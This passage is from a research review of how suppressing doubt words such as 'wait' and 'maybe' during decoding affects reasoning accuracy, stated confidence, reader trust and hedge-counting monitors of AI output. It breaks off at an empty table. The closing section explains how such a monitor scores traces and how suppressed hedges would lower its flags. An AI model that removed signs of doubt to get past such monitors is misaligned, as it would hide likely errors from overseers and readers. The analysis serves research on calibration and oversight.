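The low precision of proactive doubt supports the same conclusion. Only 24.4% of the proactive doubts that Kim and colleagues examined came when the reasoning had in fact gone wrong. How informative these doubts are depends on how often the reasoning is wrong overall. If it is wrong at 10% of all points, an error is more than twice as likely as usual where a doubt appears, but if it is wrong at 24% of them, the doubt carries almost no information. Missing an error can also do more harm than rechecking unnecessarily, because a missed error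 may make the answer wrong, while an unnecessary recheck usually wastes some tokens.

*Oops, Wait* gives a better idea of which rechecks matter because it separates uses of "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability from those after it, which mostly confirm the answer. It locates the jump by cutting traces off at successive points and prompting for the answer each time.

Two 32B models built on Qwen2.5 differed in how they used "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. Before the jump in the answer's probability, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model. But in the DeepSeek model, "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability within the next 384 tokens. A model can therefore learn to write "wait" from a small amount of training without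 learning where it helps. These are correlations, and the jump might have happened without the word.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro are more sceptical. They had GPT-4o look for traces in which the model changed its strategy partway through, usually with a cue such as "wait". Across all models and tasks, only 6.3% of traces contained such a change. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, 14.4% of the traces with a change were correct, compared with 32.7% of the others. They conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction.

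Part of that gap exists because models change strategy more on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because even on the same problem, a model is more likely to change course in an attempt that is going badly. Their second-pass experiment raised accuracy on the same problems, which suggests that reconsidering isn't harmful in itself. It seems more likely that this small model seldom reconsiders at the right time without help.

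### Reflection without the usual words

If models can reflect just as well in other words, a ban may do little harm and save little work. Under the ban on nine words, Kim and colleagues found substitutions like these:

| Usual wording | Wording under the ban |
|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check" | "But hold on, let me" |
| "Hmm" | "No, that's not quite right" |
| "Maybe" or "perhaps" | "It's possible that" |
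| "Alternatively" | "Another way to see this" |
| "Actually" | "On closer look" |

They don't report how often each substitution occurred. Since accuracy still fell, the models presumably missed some rechecks, or made them less well.

Models can also recover from an error without any cue. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, that had received no training in reasoning. It gave the models school-level word problems with worked solutions that contained deliberate errors, followed by "Wait, I made a mistake", just "Wait,", or nothing. With nothing added, the models reached the right answer more often as pre-training went on. Adding "Wait," improved accuracy, and "Wait, I made a mistake" improved it further.

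The accuracy with "Wait," followed a simple pattern:

accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of responses in which the model acknowledged an error, B is the accuracy after it did so explicitly, and A is the accuracy of recovery without acknowledgment when nothing was added. For example, if e were 40%, B 60% and A 20%, the overall accuracy would be 36%. The word therefore seems to help only when it leads the model to acknowledge the mistake, and banning it should do little harm if the model acknowledges the mistake in other words.

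The evidence for silent recovery is weaker than it appears. The study counts every right answer without an acknowledged error as implicit reflection, although the model may simply have ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem afresh. The program used to detect acknowledgements also missed about 29% of them on one set of word problems. Most of the errors came from another source, and the models corrected their own mistakes much less often, though the study tested this only on problems that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong.

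Kou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models don't need the word "wait" to reach high accuracy. They found that models mostly learn it from training data. In OLMo-3, its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the data included reasoning traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from a base model that lacked the word, 13 adopted it.

Reinforcement learning alone almost never introduced the word "wait". In 18 training runs that started from models without the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. The starting score was low partly because of the prompt format, so not all of the gain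 is better reasoning, but 91.4% is still a high score.

These models may still check their work, since a word count can't detect a recheck that opens with "Substituting back". They also learned to reason without "wait" from the start, so their results may not apply to a model that learned to begin its rechecks with "wait" and then has the word suppressed by a decoder.

### The ban on 35 markers

Yu and colleagues tested a much broader ban on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. Their list of 35 markers contains 31 different words, ignoring capitalization. Besides "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps", it includes "I", "we", "let", "like" and "using", which appear in all kinds of sentences. For comparison, they also banned ordinary words of similar frequency, such as "shown" and "number". BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro test general reasoning and academic knowledge.

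| Model and test | No ban | Reflection markers banned | Ordinary words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
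| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Banning the markers helped on the general tests and usually hurt on mathematics. But banning ordinary words had a similar effect in most rows, and the smaller model lost about 5 points on the AIME either way. Much of that loss may come from blocking common words of any kind, so it is poor evidence that the model needed the markers.

The gains are also questionable because Yu and colleagues limited each response to 4,096 tokens. The 7B model scored only 21.6% on AIME 2024 without a ban, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 54.17% for a distilled DeepSeek model of that size at the same temperature and top-p. Many responses probably hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Shortening the trace can therefore raise the score even if it makes the reasoning worse.

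The results on reflection are more convincing. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response verified or reconsidered its reasoning. When they banned the markers in the 7B model on GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained reflection still did. In one example, the model wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its solution.

Asking the models to avoid the words, instead of banning them, sometimes made "wait" more frequent on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, the instruction removed reflection from many of the 7B model's responses, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%, a larger drop than under the ban. This fits the idea that rechecking matters more than the words that introduce it, although the instruction also changed the model's style in other ways.

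### Why the results differ

Training explains some of the disagreement. *Oops, Wait* reports the effect of suppressing words more common in each model's wrong answers and, separately, words more common in its right ones. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

| Model | No suppression | Words linked to wrong answers | Words linked to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
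| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 71.2% | 74.9% |

The DeepSeek model lost the most accuracy when it couldn't write words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but". These words are more common in wrong answers, probably because the model uses them when it is having trouble with a problem, but it still does worse without them. The model trained on about 1,000 examples lost no accuracy, which fits the finding that its uses of "wait" seldom helped. So although distilled models lost the most under NoWait, imitation doesn't always make a model dependent on these words. It may matter more whether the model has learned to use them at the right moments.

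Further training can remove the dependence. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 traces in which many sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Training lets a model adapt its whole way of working, which a decoder that blocks a word mid-sentence does not. However, other training recipes made "wait" more common.

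The effect of a ban also depends on how hard the problems are. A 7B model already solves over 90% of the problems in MATH-500, so rechecking can catch few errors there, but there are many more to catch on the AIME. Models also write more words of doubt on harder problems, and Kim and colleagues found that smaller models write more of them than larger ones. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model used "wait" 75% more often than the 14B model, and "perhaps" more than three times as often. A ban therefore interferes most when a model has difficulty with a problem, which is also when a successful correction would help most.

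A longer word list prevents more rechecks because it leaves fewer synonyms available, but it also disrupts ordinary writing, as the comparison with ordinary words showed. The choice of words matters as much as their number. In *Oops, Wait*, the words linked to QwQ-32B's wrong answers included "the", "this" and "if" but not "wait". The model's loss of 4.6 points is therefore little evidence about the effect of suppressing doubt, and it doesn't conflict with NoWait's finding that QwQ-32B still performed well without "wait".

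Most bans apply throughout the response, although late rechecks seem to be the least useful. Jiang and colleagues' training method therefore penalizes high-entropy tokens only in correct responses, and only beyond the length of the shortest correct response to the same problem. For DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, the average response on four mathematics tests became 53% shorter, while accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers, so the shorter traces may not explain the rise in accuracy. But the result shows that training can remove much of the late hesitation without making a model less accurate.

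All of these suppression tests used models released by early 2025, and newer models may react differently. Kou and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens while solving 96.4% of MATH-500, compared with 3.25 times and 89.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A ban on "wait" would interrupt the newer model less often. It could still do as much damage if the remaining uses are the ones that catch errors, but the word counts don't show whether they are.

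## What happens to caveats and stated confidence in the answer

Accuracy scores can't show whether altered decoding makes wrong answers harder to recognize. If a model gives the wrong opening year for a dam, an accuracy test counts one error whether the answer is "The dam opened in 1936" or "The dam may have opened in 1936, but I could not confirm the year." Only the second answer gives the reader a reason to check.

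Decoding can change the wording of an answer directly, since the decoder may block "but" or choose "opened" over the less likely "may". It can also change the wording indirectly, by altering the reasoning trace. A model that states its confidence after reasoning can take into account that it considered two different years. If the decoder kept the second year out of the trace, the model might state 95% confidence instead of 65%, even if the decoder didn't restrict the words in the answer.

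### Hedges in the answer

No published experiment seems to have banned words of doubt during decoding and then counted the caveats in the final answers, so the direct effect has to be inferred from how decoders work. A ban that still applies during the answer will remove the listed words, but the model might give the same warning with different words, as models under a ban sometimes do in their reasoning traces.

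*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports the closest experiment on temperature. The experiment gave nine models 100 numbers from a simulated forecast, such as the risk of a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how uncertain the forecast was. The experiment repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9.

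At higher temperatures, most models became much less consistent, but their choice of words followed the numbers slightly better. GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The improvement may come partly from the scoring, because it penalizes a model for leaving phrases unused, and models use rarer phrases more often at higher temperatures.

To describe the forecast's uncertainty, the models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. Sharpening such a model would produce more of these mild hedges and fewer strong statements of certainty or uncertainty. As with "Wait", the effect depends on which wording is already the most likely. In an open answer, however, the model can also leave out the hedge, and the plain statement is often the most likely wording.

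Temperature can also change a confidence level that the model gives as a number. When GPT-4o rated how much confidence various hedges expressed, its average rating was about 20 percentage points lower at a temperature of 1 than under greedy decoding, according to *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). A gap of that size can arise if, at a temperature of 1, a model writes "90%" with probability 0.6 and "40%" with probability 0.4. Its average answer is then 70%, while greedy decoding always gives 90%. GPT-4o was rating other people's statements, but the same arithmetic applies when a model rates its own answer.

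One comparison does cover a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer trivia questions and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If 60 answers at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, and 40 answers at 65% are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

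On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.042 with greedy decoding and 0.070 with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On a second question set, NonambigQA, the two were nearly equal, at 0.195 and 0.194. The AUROC was slightly higher with greedy decoding on both sets. Greedy decoding therefore did not make this model's stated confidence less reliable, but a temperature of 0.6 is already fairly sharp, and the comparison did not test caveats in ordinary prose.

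### Expressed doubt and the spread of answers

Removing a hedge does less harm if the hedge had little to do with the model's uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, examined this link in three instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They first looked for an internal feature that controls how doubtful an answer sounds, using a method similar to the one Zhu and colleagues used for "wait". A larger Llama model scored how doubtful the answers were, and the researchers took the average difference between the internal vectors at the last token of the questions with the most doubtful answers and those with the least.

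Adding this direction to the vectors while the model answered made the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound less so. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. The vectors come from the end of the question, so the model's internal state already indicates how doubtful the answer will sound before the model starts writing it. A ban on "maybe" would leave this state in place, which is another reason to expect that models would sometimes hedge in other ways.

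They then compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which estimates the model's uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. For the Llama model, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. Many wrong answers sounded confident even though the sampled alternatives varied widely.

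Ji and colleagues used the feature to make the uncertainty expressed in answers match the semantic entropy more closely. Averaged over the three question sets, confident wrong answers from the Llama model fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. The added doubt also raised refusals from 19.1% to 27.9% and lowered correct answers from 48.5% to 46.4%. A word ban reduces expressed doubt without measuring semantic entropy, so it removes "maybe" whether the sampled answers agree or are scattered.

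### Confidence judged from a shorter trace

The indirect route depends on whether models use their reasoning to judge their confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions, about half of them factual and half mathematical. They fixed the length of the reasoning trace in advance, cutting the model off if it reached the limit and adding "Wait," to make it continue if it stopped early. The model then gave an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%.

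Stated confidence barely separated correct answers from wrong ones when the model did no reasoning (AUROC 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model was still overconfident when it was wrong.

On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. This is the clearest evidence that the better confidence scores did not simply come from better answers.

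Podolak and Verma suggest that stated confidence summarizes the alternatives that came up in the trace. A second model that saw only the trace could reconstruct much the same confidence levels, which fits this explanation. Their further conclusion, that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to draw on, is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.66 without any trace is better than chance, and Ji and colleagues found a sign of coming doubt in the model's internal vectors. But if the alternatives in the trace supply much of the estimate, a decoder that prevents the model from writing "maybe it's London" removes some of what it needs to judge its answer.

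Yoon and colleagues separated the words of doubt from the reasoning they introduce. They took the same model's finished traces, had GPT-4.1 edit them, and gave them back to the model, which then stated an answer and a confidence level. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the rest. In another, it removed every alternative and change of course, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. These are the results for TriviaQA:

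| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without words of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of course | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Accuracy hardly differed between the three traces, but stated confidence did. Without the words of doubt, the model became overconfident and almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Its answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% were usually wrong, so the AUROC rose. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise to the model using just two levels. That explanation is incomplete, because merging levels improves a ranking only if the finer distinctions were misleading.

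The edited trace would work at least as well as the original for a program that escalates every answer below 90%, but a person who takes "95%" literally would be worse off with it. When the alternatives were also missing, both measures got worse. The pattern was the same on NonambigQA.

The two edited versions roughly approximate what a word ban might do. The second row is the better guide if the model keeps checking under the ban and only avoids "maybe", and the third is better if the ban stops it from considering alternatives. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.1 edited the text after it was written, whereas a ban changes what the model writes next. The third version was also more one-sided than most real traces would be under a ban. Still, this comparison is the best available evidence that suppressing doubt in the trace can make the answer overconfident without lowering accuracy.

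The same paper's wider comparison, which covers six reasoning models and six sets of questions, supports this. The reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 cases. However, the main results for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the count may be slightly off. In a separate test where Qwen3-32B expressed its confidence only in words, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with reasoning and 0.169 without.

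The length of a trace seems to matter less for calibration than its content. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to force more reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. Methods such as CGRS also leave thousands of tokens in a typical mathematical trace, far more than the few hundred that were enough for factual questions in Podolak and Verma's test. But on mathematics, their model needed about 3,500 tokens before its stated confidence was about as useful as semantic entropy, so shortening traces could do more harm there.

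One study found that longer reasoning makes overconfidence worse. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from climate reports and asked it to guess whether experts had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

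In this task, unlike the others, the model was estimating someone else's confidence, and a longer trace gave it no new evidence about what the experts had decided. With a web search, accuracy on the climate statements rose from at most 45.0% to 88.3%. The result is good reason to doubt that more reasoning always improves confidence estimates, but it is weaker evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

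### Suppressing phrases linked to overconfidence

Suppressing words might also reduce overconfidence if the words are chosen for that purpose. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such phrases in the reasoning of nine models on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option after "So, the answer is". They then used regression to find phrases whose presence in the reasoning was associated with higher or lower confidence.

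Surprisingly, several phrases with "wait" or "hmm" were correlated with higher confidence in the distilled DeepSeek models, while "perhaps" was correlated with lower confidence. Banning the "wait" and "hmm" phrases might therefore lower confidence, and banning "perhaps" might raise it. But the regression shows only a correlation, and a model may write "wait, let me double-check" mainly when it already has an answer.

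To test for a causal effect, they prompted each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. As a check, they also prompted it to use those phrases. They did not change the decoder.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, avoid phrases | ECE, use phrases | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, avoid phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% |
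| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% |

Telling the models to avoid the phrases improved ECE for seven of the nine, but telling them to use the phrases also improved it for five. The second result is hard to explain if the phrases themselves cause overconfidence. The two opposite instructions had almost the same effect on Qwen3. Any extra instruction may have changed the reasoning enough to affect ECE.

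The distilled Llama model has the lowest ECE in the table because it got worse at answering. Its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options, and its AUROC dropped from 0.691 to 0.528. A model that guesses at random and gives each of four options 25% is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers are useless.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from Nemotron, where avoiding the phrases lowered ECE and raised accuracy and AUROC, while using them changed little. So suppressing chosen words can probably make some models less overconfident. There is no evidence yet that a decoder could achieve this with a fixed list, since the same phrase often had opposite effects in different models.

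### How much hedges reveal to begin with

Losing hedges matters less if they were a poor guide to errors, and most models hedge too rarely for their hedges to be a good guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that didn't identify its subject. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" came without the chief's name. The study did not ask the models for a confidence level and counted only the hedges they wrote unprompted.

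The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and using the wording to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of 0.56. When a question was incomplete, the models usually gave no sign that they were guessing. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions.

Suppose a decoder removed every hedge and changed nothing else. At these rates, about 443 of 1,000 attempted answers would be wrong. Readers would lose useful warnings on about 109 of those wrong answers, along with false alarms on about 62 right ones. The other 334 wrong answers had no hedge to remove.

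The loss is real but, at least in this test, smaller than the word "warning" suggests. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was a reason for more suspicion, but unhedged answers were still wrong too often to be trusted.

The settings may have made hedges rarer than usual. All five models ran at a temperature of 0, which probably removed any hedges that sharpening suppresses. They were also told to answer concisely, and their reasoning was switched off or at its lowest setting. Sadi and colleagues did not run the same questions at a temperature of 1, which would have shown directly how many hedges greedy decoding removes.

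Models readily state a confidence level when asked, but it tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap grew with difficulty because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, so stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where readers most need it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that admissions of uncertainty in reasoning traces are often unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it.

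A hedge could still be useful if a model used it consistently, even with a meaning of its own. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is about 80% sure, and a regular user could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedged sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share that didn't contradict the sentence. If two of ten contradicted it, the confidence was 80%. They then averaged the confidence across all sentences with "perhaps" to find what the word meant for that model on that task.

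Within one task, this average predicted the confidence behind new uses of the word fairly well, with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different task, the error was 12 to 29 points. Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence, so a reader could learn little from the difference between "possibly" and "probably".

Models ranked the hedges in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 when unhedged sentences counted as a separate category and 0.27 when they were left out. A decoder may therefore lose little information about this model's confidence when it turns "possibly" into "probably", but it loses much more when it removes the hedge.

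### How readers respond to hedges

Hedges protect readers only if readers act on them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (a different team from the Kim and colleagues discussed earlier) tested the effect of hedging in "*I'm Not Sure, But...*" (2024). In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. The gain seemed to come from following fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The wording of a caveat may therefore matter as well as its presence, and banning first-person hedges so that only impersonal ones remain could weaken the warning.

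Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared hedges with plain statements, which is closer to what happens when a decoder removes a hedge. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, together with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

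Readers evidently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. If this holds more widely, deleting "perhaps" has about the same effect as adding "I'm certain". But the experiment probably overstates how strongly people respond. Participants had little knowledge of their own and never saw the answer, so the opening words were almost their only evidence. Looking something up also took them no effort, whereas a busy reader may ignore a hedge.

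In further experiments, new groups of 25 people decided on each of 50 questions whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up, then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. For one group, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 questions. These participants scored lower on those 20 questions and on the later ones, even though the AI's wording was reliable again by then. This suggests that a few confidently wrong answers can change how people use later ones.

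More detailed warnings don't always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared showing uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Showing it for the relations between parts of the answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less, but didn't make them agree more. Some seem to have used the display instead of checking. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites another study in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. A caveat can make a system seem more careful, so readers may trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

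### When hedges make people reject correct answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested underconfidence by having the AI hedge on five right answers among the first 20 questions for another group. These participants scored lower too, because they looked up answers they could have relied on. Unlike overconfidence, underconfidence did not seem to reduce scores once the AI's wording became reliable again.

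Whether a hedge is worth obeying depends on how often hedged answers are wrong and how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs c points and looking it up scores zero. Relying on the answer pays off only if the chance of error is below

1/(1 + c)

With equal stakes (c = 1), the limit is 50%. In Sadi and colleagues' test, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the best policy would be to look up the hedged answers and rely on the unhedged ones. Removing the hedges would hurt the reader in this case. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might with a drug dose, the limit falls to 10%. The reader should then look up both kinds of answer, so the hedges make no difference to the decision.

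The result is different for a more accurate model. If 20% of its hedged answers are wrong and stakes are equal, relying on 100 of them earns 80 − 20 = 60 points, while looking them all up earns none. Readers who reject every answer containing "perhaps" would give up 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, and would do better if the decoder removed the hedges. At the higher stakes, the hedges would be well worth keeping, because relying on those 100 answers would lose 100 points.

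A model that hedged every answer would be even worse, because readers couldn't use its hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones. They would either check everything or learn to ignore the warnings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a tool meant to avoid both problems by rewriting answers to match a measured level of confidence. A decoder that only blocks words can make hedges rarer, but it can't move them from right answers to wrong ones.

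## Automated monitors that read doubt in the output

An automated monitor can process every response, including the reasoning trace if it has access, and escalate those that show signs of doubt. Most readers see only the final answer and judge answers one at a time. Some monitors count words of doubt, while others use token probabilities, and a decoder that suppresses doubt can change both. Nobody seems to have tested such a monitor on suppressed output, so the effect can only be estimated from how the monitors work.

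### Weighing hedges against checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, describe a monitor that needs only one reasoning trace and the model's stated confidence. They built it for commercial services, which don't return token probabilities for the reasoning. Sampling ten answers per question would also work there, but it costs about ten times as much. The monitor's main signal is a ratio:

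score = h / (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hedges in the trace, such as "maybe", and v is the number of verification phrases, such as "let me check". Adding 1 to v avoids division by zero. The score assumes that a doubt matters less if the model follows it up. Six hedges give a score of 6 with no verification phrases and 1 with five. An empty "let me verify" counts as much as a real check, and the ratio doesn't reflect which doubt a check resolved.

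Models express doubt in different words, so Pandey and colleagues built separate word lists for each model:

1. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that speakers use when they are uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. They kept the words that at least three of the four models gave in at least three of their five runs.
2. They turned these words into vectors with an embedding model, which puts words with similar meanings close together, and kept the ten words nearest the centre of each group. The hedges included "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", and the verification words included "check" and "recheck".
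3. They collected 90 traces from the model they wanted to monitor and listed every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. This step needs no answer key.
4. They counted a phrase as a hedge if its vector was clearly closer to the hedges than to the verification words, and as a verification phrase in the opposite case. They dropped the rest.

The last two steps can make a large difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.83 with the full lists and 0.70 with only the starting words. The procedure involves some judgement, because Pandey and colleagues chose each model's cut-offs by inspecting how well the phrases separated, although they describe it as free of manual curation.

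The filtering removed "hmm" from the verification words, and "wait" is not among the ten starting words in either group. Banning "wait" alone might therefore affect the score only indirectly, by changing what the model writes next.

### Accepting traces without hedges

Pandey and colleagues tested the monitor on seven models with multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which gave 5,455 usable responses. The trace contained no hedge in 1,384 of these (25.4%), and 1,330 of those answers (96.1%) were correct. Accuracy over all responses was about 80.5%, judging by the improvement they report for the full policy.

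That leaves about 1,010 errors among the 4,071 traces with at least one hedge. A hedge is a weak sign of error, since about three in four of these answers were right. The absence of hedges is a much stronger sign that the answer is correct.

The rule may be more accurate than 96.1%. One person re-examined the 54 apparent errors and found that 30 were grading problems, such as a wrong answer key, and 16 came from ambiguous questions. Only eight were clear mistakes by the model, which would put the accuracy at 99.4%. But the audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it would have missed any wrong answers that a faulty key marked as right. It also didn't cover the other 4,071 responses, so the 99.4% isn't comparable with the overall 80.5%.

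Some of the rule's success may come from pooling different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, supplied 60% of the hedge-free traces but only 29% of the responses. If these two models were also more accurate in general, the pooled figure would overstate how well a lack of hedges predicts a correct answer. But the rule also worked within single models. It accepted 233 of GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 77 of Qwen3-14B's, and 96.1% of the answers were correct in each case.

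Summaries written by providers seem to leave out some hedges from the full traces. The monitor had only such summaries for Claude, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 35.4% of them contained no hedge, compared with 17.7% of the full traces from the four open-weight models. Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap to compression, although differences between the models could also explain it. The share of summaries with no hedge was 53.3% for Claude but 0.9% for Gemini, which also had the loosest cut-off for counting a phrase as a hedge. The ratio separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well on summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against 0.77 on full traces.

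### The two-stage policy

The zero-hedge rule is the first stage of a policy that decides whether to accept each answer or defer it. If the trace has no hedges, the monitor accepts the answer. Otherwise it combines the ratio r with the stated confidence V:

s = (μᵣ − r)/σᵣ + (V − μᵥ)/σᵥ

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from the 90 traces used to find the markers. The monitor accepts the answer if s is at least 0 and defers it otherwise. Suppose the average ratio is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the average confidence is 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with a ratio of 1 and a confidence of 90% has s = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the monitor accepts it. An answer with a ratio of 4 and the same confidence has s = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the monitor defers it.

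The full policy accepted 70.7% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were correct. It accepted about 400 of the roughly 1,060 wrong answers and deferred the other 660 or so, along with about 930 correct ones. An operator can raise the threshold above 0 to catch more errors, but this also escalates more correct answers.

### What suppression would do to the score

The following figures are illustrations, not measurements. They start from a trace with six hedges and five verification phrases.

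| Change to the trace | h | v | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
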